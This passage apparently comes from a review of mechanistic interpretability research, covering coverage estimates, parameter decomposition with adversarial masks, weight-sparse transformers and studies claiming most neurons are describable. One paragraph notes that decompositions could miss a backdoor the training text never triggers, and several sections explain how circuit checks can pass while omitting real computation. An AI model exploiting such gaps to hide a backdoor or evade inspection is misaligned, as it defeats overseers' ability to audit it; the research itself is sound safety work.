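Researchers could adapt it by giving a predictor the problem, the model's answer and the confidence signals, and measuring how much its accuracy improves when it also gets the explanation. But with only 30 different problems, a small improvement would be hard to distinguish from chance.

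### Measuring coverage on a random sample

None of these studies reports the share of randomly drawn prompts that its method explains. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for passages from Wikipedia, but kept only passages where the model correctly predicted the next word with a probability of at most 80% and that word wasn't a common one like "the". Only a few percent of candidate passages passed these filters.

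A language model then rated the graphs for interest, and people reviewed ten of them and found two interesting. One was for the prompt "the highway begins to follow the North", which the model under study continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the passage hadn't mentioned water, perhaps because the model was preparing to name a river. The search was for surprising graphs, and nobody judged whether the others explained their prompts, so the two interesting graphs don't imply a coverage of 0.2%.

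A coverage study would first have to define its population, such as all requests in a month's log, and then choose a random token from each answer. It should keep dull prompts and wrong answers, and count a graph that nobody can read as a failure.

The researchers would also need to settle in advance whether to use neurons or learned features, where to set the pruning threshold, and how to rank components. The ranking method can make a real difference. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found that weaker methods gave clearly different results from theirs about which MLP layers matter, though not about which attention heads do. Their method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for finding circuits, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

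A test of these accounts would then need a pass mark. An account might pass, for instance, if it correctly predicts the effects of at least eight of ten interventions and the model's answers to at least eight of ten new prompts. Someone who hasn't seen the account should choose the interventions and prompts. An account with shuffled labels should fail the same test.

If software judges some of the accounts, its mistakes will bias the result. Let C be the true coverage, s the share of good accounts that the software passes, and f the share of bad accounts that it passes. The share it passes overall is

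q = Cs + (1 − C)f, so C = (q − f)/(s − f).

Suppose true coverage is 25%, s is 90% and f is 20%. The software would pass 37.5% of the accounts, which is 1.5 times the true share. People could estimate s and f by judging 100 randomly chosen graphs themselves. They would need to do this carefully, because if they estimated f at 10%, they would calculate a coverage of 34% from the same results.

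## Decomposing a model's weights, and training models with sparse weights

A list of learned features can leave out part of a model, which is why attribution graphs need error nodes. Working with the weights avoids this problem, because everything a model computes comes from applying its weights to the input. But a single weight in an ordinary model rarely means anything by itself, so researchers have tried two ways to make the parts readable without losing completeness. Parameter decomposition splits an existing model's weights into simpler pieces that add up to the original. Weight-sparse training produces a new model in which nearly all the weights are zero, so there are far fewer connections to explain.

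### Pieces that add up to the original weights

The most developed version of parameter decomposition comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It rewrites each weight matrix W as

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each term U_cV_cᵀ is a parameter subcomponent. It measures how strongly the input points in the direction V_c and outputs that amount of the direction U_c. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the decomposition can represent mechanisms in superposition. Δ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents, so adding it always recovers the matrix exactly.

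Knowing that the pieces sum exactly to the original weights guarantees very little, since a matrix can be split in infinitely many ways. The researchers want each piece to matter only on certain inputs. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example of a model's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France. Removing this fact from the weights should not change the output on prompts that don't need it.

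A second network therefore learns to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g_c at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). Training penalizes high importance, so most values fall to zero. It also penalizes subcomponents that are important at very many tokens, partly because some earlier decompositions had combined two unrelated functions in one component.

To check the predictions, the method multiplies every subcomponent by a mask m_c and runs the model with the altered weights:

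W′ = Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ, where g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 must stay at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Δ always has an importance of 0. Training penalizes any difference between the model's outputs with W′ and its outputs with W.

### Why the masks have to vary

Setting each mask equal to its subcomponent's importance removes everything unimportant at once, but checking only this case can miss subcomponents whose effects cancel. If one subcomponent adds 3 to the score for a word and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both could count as unimportant. Removing only one would change the score and reveal the mistake.

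Random masks catch simple cases like this, but they can miss many small effects. Suppose 100 subcomponents judged unimportant each change a score by 0.1, half of them raising it and half lowering it. Random masks would typically shift the total by about 0.3. An adversarial search, which looks for the masks that do the most damage, could keep all the subcomponents that lower the score and remove all those that raise it, reducing the score by 5.

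Varying the masks also rules out decompositions that reproduce the model's outputs without describing the model. For example, a decomposition could contain a separate piece for each training prompt that produces the right output on that prompt and is labeled unimportant on all others. It would pass a test that used only the pieces labeled important, but it would fail when the masks also switched on pieces that belong to other prompts.

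The method took about a year to reach this form. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, in which every component was a vector as long as the network's entire list of weights. It used gradients to estimate which components mattered on an input and kept the top few. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced the full-length vectors with the smaller subcomponents, and replaced the gradient estimates and top-few selection with learned causal importance and random masks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes this second version as a more practical way to reach the same goal. Until 2026, researchers mostly applied these methods to toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues then added the adversarial masks and the penalty on frequent use, and decomposed a whole language model, apart from the matrices that convert tokens to activations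 and back.

### Ten thousand pieces of a small language model

The model has four layers and 67 million weights, about 28 million of them in the 24 matrices that the researchers decomposed. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, and the decomposition used about 10,000. On average, 205 were causally important at each token position, so even a simple prompt involves hundreds.

This list seems more definite than a dictionary of features. When the researchers made between half and four times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000 (by a slightly different count). Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all the entries they were given, and many of the extra ones came from feature splitting. The subcomponents also cover attention, which the original attribution graphs couldn't explain. For example, one subcomponent for queries and one for keys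 capture most of a general tendency to attend to the previous token, even though several heads carry out this behavior.

All the subcomponents together, without Δ, have a loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. When the researchers kept only the subcomponents with an importance above zero for each token, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after only 12% of its training. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, which replaced the activations at only one layer, is similar at 10%, but the comparison is rough because the models differ so much in size.

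As with dictionaries of features, researchers could still miss a backdoor that the training text never triggers. The sum would include the backdoor's weights, but they might be spread over many pieces that look unimportant or unrelated. *Interpreting language model parameters*, a post about the work, discusses the opposite problem, in which many circuits in one layer all run on every token and the method would struggle to separate them.

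### How the model predicts "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". To find out how it makes this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that keeps the prediction likely under both random and adversarial masks. They found a set of 150 and traced two main routes through it.

The first route starts with subcomponents in the first MLP layer that respond to "princess". Attention in the last layer then carries the information that the person is female to the position of "lost". Removing one subcomponent at the end of this route changes the full model's top prediction to "his". The second route responds to the verb "lost" and makes pronouns such as "her" more likely.

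The researchers then repeated the search with the obvious check alone, in which everything unimportant disappears at once. This time they found just six subcomponents, which corresponded almost exactly to the strongest parts of the two routes. The probability of "her" depends heavily on how the two graphs are tested:

| Graph | Everything else removed | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
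| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six-part graph's prediction disappears under adversarial masks, so the subcomponents outside the graph matter a great deal. Without this test, the graph would look like an excellent explanation, because it is short, makes sense, and gives the right answer with more confidence than the model does. It also predicts "her" for "The lady lost".

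### Graphs that do better than the model

Bushnaq and colleagues found that graphs pruned without adversarial masks often do much better on the task than the model, with accuracy close to 100%, which suggests that the graphs do not describe the model. The real model gives 41% of its probability to words other than "her", so a graph that gives them 3% or 10% must have left out some of the computation behind them. The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but they don't suppress the model's routes to other words.

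Pruning with random masks alone didn't solve the problem. The resulting graph had 14 subcomponents, and its probability for "her" also fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks.

Ordinary masking can even make an important layer look unnecessary. Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the second attention layer's output at the last position reduces this to 0.015. When the researchers removed the corresponding subcomponents from their graph of 158 parts, the probability stayed at about 1.000 with ordinary masking but fell to 0.021 with adversarial masking.

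The researchers think the problem probably affects any method that looks for an important subset of a large network by masking the rest without an adversary. A large share of published work on circuits uses such methods.

It is harder to say how strong the adversary should be. After 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, the KL divergence between the decomposed model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, where 0 means identical. After 320 steps it was 40, so the predictions barely resembled the original's. This test may be partly unfair to the decomposition, because a strong enough adversary can combine tiny, irrelevant effects into a large one. The proofs about small networks had a similar problem with noise. Bushnaq and colleagues have no settled answer, but they suggest requiring the decomposition to be robust enough for the removals that researchers are likely to make in practice.

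### What this means for earlier circuits

The best-known circuit in a language model, the 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name, does not reproduce most of the model's errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) set the other heads to average values and found that the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model gets right, but on only 15% of those it gets wrong. Circuits from three automatic methods reproduced between 11% and 42% of the errors. One of these circuits scored 1.49 on faithfulness, where the full model scores 1, because it favored the right name more strongly than the model does.

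Some of this gap is expected, because a model's errors are often close calls that a small inaccuracy in the circuit can flip. But for this task the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. They also let more heads work normally at particular positions in the sentence. With 63 such additions, the circuit reproduced 75% of the errors in a new test set, up from 14%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. So the original circuit left out computation that helps determine the model's answers.

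Two circuits with little overlap can both preserve a model's performance on a task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this strong circuit non-uniqueness.

The recent neuron circuits need similar scrutiny. The tests in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* show that the chosen neurons matter, but they don't show that the rest are irrelevant. Nobody seems to have tried adversarial masks on these circuits, so the figure of about 200 neurons may be too low.

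Attribution graphs are probably less vulnerable, because researchers prune them by estimated influence rather than by searching for whichever small set gives the best answer. But they have a different weakness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known mechanism, that a transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that produce the same behavior.

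These problems also affect coverage figures. A study that used ordinary masking would count "The princess lost" as explained by six subcomponents, whereas one that used adversarial masking would reject that account, which people understand. The 150-part graph does much better under adversarial masking and comes closest to passing, but nobody yet understands all of it, and the researchers didn't try to.

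The estimate of a quarter of prompts for Claude 3.5 Haiku is still useful, because interventions such as the swap from Texas to California confirmed that the published examples include real steps. But the estimate doesn't measure the share of prompts where researchers found all the steps that matter.

### Models trained with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also try to make the model itself simpler. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

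They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 (a probability of about 86% for the right answer) with every other part fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

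1. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. The sign of that value determines which mark the model writes.

Another circuit predicts whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This explanation implies that the model should wrongly predict one bracket for a very long nested list, because the extra tokens dilute the average. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the full sparse model and found that ordinary models of similar ability make the same mistake. Correctly predicting an unexpected error is much stronger evidence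 for an explanation than a low loss in a pruned circuit.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect such models to ever match the best ordinary ones.

They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing one. They trained the two to work together through "bridges", learned maps that translate one model's activations into the other's at each layer. A computation can start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and the training aims to make the result match the ordinary model's prediction. In one test, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark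 and translated that change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

These results suggest that a bridge can translate between the two models' representations of quotation mark type, but they don't show that the ordinary model uses the same nine connections. Both tests used four-layer models, and Gao and colleagues call the tests preliminary. Building a bridged sparse model for one important subject, such as deception or refusals, might take fewer resources, but it would mean giving up on listing everything.

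### Readable circuits that the model doesn't use

Even a sparse model's circuits can be misleading. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from February 2026, also found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. It then tried the pruning method on a nonsense task that the model had no reason to have learned, which was to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the "right" word a probability of over 95%. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

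Other circuits got the right answer by a different method from the model's. In one, an attention head that attended specifically to the person's name in the original model attended evenly to the whole sentence after pruning. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes responded only to names.

The replication also pruned a model on sentences with one man and one woman, where the correct pronoun refers to the first person. A circuit can choose the right pronoun using either name, since the two people always have opposite genders. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it must mostly have used the first name. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs found the circuit that uses the second name, which gets the same-gender sentences wrong.

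These experiments removed nodes by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zero gives smaller circuits that may be less faithful. The results are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. But Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, the stricter test from Redwood Research.

### Describing weights one at a time

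Pruning picks out the weights that matter for one task. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine. The others presumably matter for other tasks, so explaining the circuit doesn't fully explain its components.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe individual weights across all the text a model handles. They removed one weight from the MLP layers, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when that weight matters. In one sparse model, a weight mattered mostly around words like "called" and "shouted". A rule passed if it applied to at most half of all positions, restoring the weight only at those positions undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere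 else undid at most 25%.

They then tested the rules on ten new samples of text. Reliable rules existed for 15% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model and 9.6% in another sparse model. The rates were 1.5% for an ordinary model with the same design as the second sparse model, and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, a small research model. Sparse training therefore made reliable rules much more common. Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter had reliable rules.

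A sparse model's weights are a complete list of its parts, but in the better of these two models only about one in seven nonzero weights has a reliable description. These descriptions are rules for when a weight matters, so even a reliable one for every weight would not explain what the weights compute together.

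## The finding that most neurons can be described

The neurons in a model's MLP layers are another complete list of parts that is the same for every researcher. Most researchers stopped using this list because individual neurons seemed to make little sense. Two 2023 studies estimated that people could understand very few neurons. But in late 2026, researchers at Goodfire reported that they could describe most neurons in much larger models.

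### Low scores in 2023

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a language model with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A rater used a rubric to score neurons out of 14, and the median score was 0. Nick Cammarata explains in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a 0 meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

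Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had started the other study at OpenAI. The researchers used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, and scored the descriptions by simulation:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, along with the neuron's activity on each token, and writes a short description.
2. GPT-4 then sees only the description and some text, and guesses how active the neuron is on each token.
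3. The score is based on the correlation between the guesses and the real activity.

Suppose a neuron responds to both cats and cars, and its real activity on four tokens is 0, 8, 0 and 8. A description that mentions only cats might lead to guesses of 0, 10, 0 and 0, which have a correlation of 0.58 with the real values. A description that covers both might lead to guesses of 0, 10, 0 and 10, for a correlation of 1.

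Cammarata says that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Some of the other 98.3% may also be interpretable, because GPT-4 may have written a poor description of a simple neuron or applied a good description badly.

### Retraining an image network

In an essay published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with a famous neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

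One neuron is weak evidence, but Cammarata also retrained the whole network, keeping its size and training data the same and adding later improvements in architecture that help deep layers learn. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable, but Cammarata found 99% to 100% of those in the retrained network's last layer easy to interpret.

Cammarata then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. The neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one has a separate neuron for each kind. This result counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces a network to combine unrelated things, since the small versions should then have had the messiest neurons.

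This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons isn't what made InceptionV1 hard to interpret. It is weaker evidence about language models, because an image classifier learns to sort pictures into categories that people have already named, so it isn't surprising that its last layer can be made readable. The result also depends on Cammarata's own judgment of what counted as easy to interpret.

The essay also withdraws an example that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses the combination, and knows of no other published circuit of that kind. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues still show that superposition can happen, but not how common it is in real models.

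Neurons seem less useful for explaining some other image networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* examines AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Explanations based on its neurons were less complete and harder to understand than ones based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1 and lacks the same improvements.

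### Recursive generalization

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining messy neurons come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it combined two unrelated patterns.

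Superposition instead predicts that a network can combine completely unrelated features, because it combines features that rarely interfere with one another. To see whether this happens, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1's original architecture and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret during training. These neurons seemed to spread to closely related features.

If Cammarata is right, a neuron's main job gives researchers some idea of where to look for its other jobs. But a chain of small steps can link very different concepts, and people are good at inventing connections after the fact. Researchers could check for this with a blind test in which judges see pairs of concepts, half from the same neuron and half from different neurons, and try to tell which are which. If the judges did no better than chance, the connections would not help predict a neuron's other jobs.

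Neurons can also be polysemantic for reasons that involve neither superposition nor recursive generalization. Bricken and colleagues give an example with four equally likely situations, A to D, each followed by a different word. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model's average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it turns on for A and B, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors giving the neuron two meanings. The loss would be the same for A and C, so in this example the two meanings need not be related.

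*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three more possible causes of messy neurons. The simplest is that a network has enough neurons for its features but doesn't align each feature with a single neuron. If two features point diagonally across the plane formed by two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. Ruling out superposition therefore isn't enough to establish that recursive generalization is the main cause of messy neurons, though it might be.

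### The 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B

Neurons in modern language models are slightly more complicated than those in the toy networks. A neuron in many current models has two lists of weights, g and u, and its activity is

h = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The first factor works as a gate. It is close to zero when g·x is very negative and close to g·x when g·x is large and positive. If g·x is 4, the gate is about 3.9, so h is about 7.9 when u·x is 2 and about −7.9 when u·x is −2. The neuron adds h times a fixed direction to the residual stream, so positive and negative values of h have opposite effects. Cammarata calls the positive and negative sides the neuron's two poles and counts them separately.

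In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

The essay warns readers not to take these percentages too seriously, for several reasons:

- Including weaker activations tends to add related jobs. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines.
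- Someone has to decide what counts as one job. The same idiom in two languages could be one job or two.
- The software makes mistakes. It listed unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it looked only at earlier text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

About 97% of the strong activations that Cammarata examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small. Cammarata included an overall score partly because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

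The 90% is a share of poles, so if a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so 2% to 4% of its poles is between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. Leaving those out matters little when describing typical neurons, but it is a large gap in a safety check.

### Removing the weakest activations

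Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested neurons more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses a few blocks of neurons (experts) for each token, and one shared expert runs on every token.

They first asked how many active neurons the model needs at once. In every layer and for every token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss was 2.9% higher than the unmodified model's.

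Researchers who want to explain one prediction can ignore most of the expert neurons without losing much accuracy on average. This doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless, because the strongest neurons are different for each token.

A 2.9% rise in loss isn't trivial. If loss is inversely proportional to the 0.05 power of training computation, as in an early scaling law for language models, the rise is equivalent to training the model with about 56% as much computation. That is still much better than the result for OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, which was equivalent to training with 10% as much.

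The average could also hide serious damage to particular abilities. If the normal loss is 2 per token, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058 on average, but all of it could come from 1 token in 100. The loss on those tokens would then rise by 5.8, making the correct token about 330 times less likely. Reasoning seems to depend on some weaker activity, since Tigges and colleagues describe restoring reasoning by bringing back "double-negative" activations, in which both factors of h are negative.

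The test also removes all the weak activations together. Their effects can cancel, which hides how much individual parts matter, as Bushnaq and colleagues found with parameter subcomponents. Removing only the weakly active neurons that help a certain prediction could do much more damage.

### The shared expert and larger models

The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the 7.8% of neurons Tigges and colleagues kept excludes the shared expert, which they left untouched. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough to stay within the same rise in loss.

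To see whether the result holds elsewhere, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The share of neurons a model needed fell with size in all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), but the number it needed rose:

| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 and 286,000 |
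| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 and 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Someone trying to explain a single token therefore has to consider and combine about 20 times as many neurons in the largest model as in the smallest, though each one may be easier to describe.

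Some of the apparent simplicity may also come from the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent to them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. For example, a neuron that receives only computer code can look selective without distinguishing code from poetry. But inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this test on the model Goodfire studied, where the router depends much less on which token it is handling.

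### How well the descriptions work

People usually decide whether a neuron is polysemantic by comparing the texts that activate it. Tigges and colleagues instead trace which earlier neurons activate it and how its output affects later neurons, then group its activations into "modes" with similar causes and effects. Activations on texts about different subjects can therefore belong to the same mode.

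Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The others usually had only a few. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. The researchers tested the descriptions by having another model judge them.

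The first test was whether the judge could predict if a neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when it had to tell passages where the neuron fired from random text. If there were equally many of each, guessing would be right 50% of the time. But this comparison is easy, because the description "Colorado" is enough to reject a recipe or a page of algebra, whether or not the neuron also fires on mentions of Utah.

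The 95% figure would also be much less impressive in monitoring ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 1 passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages where it does and 5% of those where it doesn't. Out of 1,000 passages, the judge would flag about 51, and only about one of those would strongly activate the neuron.

The second test resembles OpenAI's simulation from 2023, but it measures how much a wrong guess affects the model. The researchers ablate the neuron, which raises the loss, and then replace its activity with the judge's guesses. The score can be written as

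recovered share = (L_off − L_sim) / (L_off − L_best),

where L_off is the loss with the neuron switched off, L_sim is the loss with the guessed activity, and L_best is the loss at the best restoration that the test allows. Leaving the neuron off scores 0%. In the range where neurons are highly active, the descriptions scored 73%.

That 73% is a share of the damage that restoration could undo, which may be less than the total. Suppose ablation raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010 and the best possible restoration lowers it to 2.002. Recovering 73% of that 0.008 difference would lower the loss to about 2.004, undoing only 58% of the total damage.

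This is a better test than a correlation, because a description can't get a high score by predicting activity that makes no difference to the model. But a score for single neurons doesn't show what would happen if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once, since small errors might cancel or build up from layer to layer. Successfully simulating a whole layer from its descriptions would be much stronger evidence that they explain the layer.

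In the third test, the judge used the descriptions to write new texts, which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. It would be hard to write such texts from a description that merely fit a few old examples. This shows that the description captures something that activates the neuron, though the neuron may also respond to other things.

The figures from 2023 and 2026 measure such different things that the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't tell us how much neurons themselves have changed:

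| Source | Model | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer model | A rater's score out of 14 | Median of 0 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with good enough simulations | About 1.7% |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Accuracy at predicting firing, against random text | 95% |
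| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Share of restorable damage recovered | 73% |

Neurons in newer models may be easier to describe, but the tools for describing them have also improved and the tests are different. Researchers could separate these effects by running the new agents on GPT-2 XL and scoring their descriptions with the old method.

### What neurons write

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found further support for studying neurons. They looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output.

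One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on questions about a password-cracking tool and on questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging, but a neuron could still add unrelated concepts on different occasions. A label for the output can also leave out important information. "Adds John" is accurate for both questions, but it doesn't identify which question the model is answering.

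Their results for facts are similarly mixed. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so the fact was usually not contained in a single neuron. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so researchers could still interpret its parts.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* had already found small circuits made of neurons. The new studies add evidence that individual neurons in those circuits often have descriptions that predict what they do.

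### The debate over the essay

Some researchers saw Cammarata's essay as a major moment in the history of science. But according to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford said it was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

Jacob Hilton of ARC objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure need not conflict with Cammarata's 90%, because the two measure different things. A neuron can have one main function even if no one knows how the model computes its answers. ARC also has an extremely strict standard for understanding a network.

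Cammarata replied that some people had taken the claims too far. The finding has limits and is not a full solution, and it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Potts's complaint applies better to the essay than to the paper by Tigges and colleagues, which tests specific predictions. Hilton's objection applies to both.

The debate also has commercial stakes. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* describes talks between OpenAI and Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, in which OpenAI's chief executive took particular interest in Cammarata's work. These stakes make tests by researchers outside Goodfire more valuable, though they aren't a reason to reject the results. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% estimate with a separate labeling study.

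Another objection concerns the text used in the tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters argues that interpretability matters most when a model does something new, so success on familiar text could be misleading. The post suggests several harder kinds of text:

- patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt, such as observations from a randomly generated process
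- gibberish, and strange tokens or phrases that trigger odd behavior
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasize during training
- jailbreaks and malicious requests.

It also proposes that an explanation should help someone predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt alone. This standard is demanding for neuron descriptions. If a prompt mentions Denver, most people can guess that a Colorado neuron will fire, and learning that it did tells them little about the model's answer.

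The texts used in the third test by Tigges and colleagues partly address this objection because they go beyond the collection of 10 billion tokens. But the judge wrote them to match the descriptions, so they can't show that a neuron described as firing on polite refusals, for example, also fires on a certain string of gibberish. To find that out, researchers would have to run the model on unusual text first and then check whether the descriptions had predicted the result.

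### From neurons to behaviors

Even perfect descriptions of 90% of neurons wouldn't explain 90% of a model's behaviors, because each behavior uses many neurons. Suppose a behavior counts as explained only if every neuron it uses has a good description, and each neuron independently has a 90% chance of having one. A behavior that uses 20 neurons would be explained 12% of the time. One that uses 200, as in the circuits for choosing between "have" and "has", would be explained less than one time in a billion. If 97% of neurons had good descriptions, the chance for 200 neurons would still be 0.2%.

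This calculation is probably too pessimistic. Many of the 200 neurons make only a small difference, so a satisfactory account could omit some of their descriptions. If the poorly described neurons are rarely active, most prompts might not involve them. Coverage of behaviors could therefore be higher or lower than coverage of neurons, depending on which neurons lack good descriptions.

Good descriptions of individual neurons also don't show how the neurons work together. If a model correctly names the capital of the state containing Dallas, accurate labels for its "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" neurons wouldn't reveal whether it worked out the state first or had memorized the answer. Lindsey and colleagues needed interventions to settle that for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

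The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token, so even a short answer of 300 tokens involves about 86 million neuron activations. Software could attach a description to each, but someone would still have to work out which ones matter and why.

Descriptions of MLP neurons also leave out attention and the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream uses superposition but MLP neurons probably don't. The residual stream needs much more compression because its few thousand numbers carry information from neurons in many layers, and using superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference. Linsefors also notes that parameter decomposition found fewer active pieces in MLP layers than there were neurons, whereas one would expect more if each neuron served many unrelated functions.

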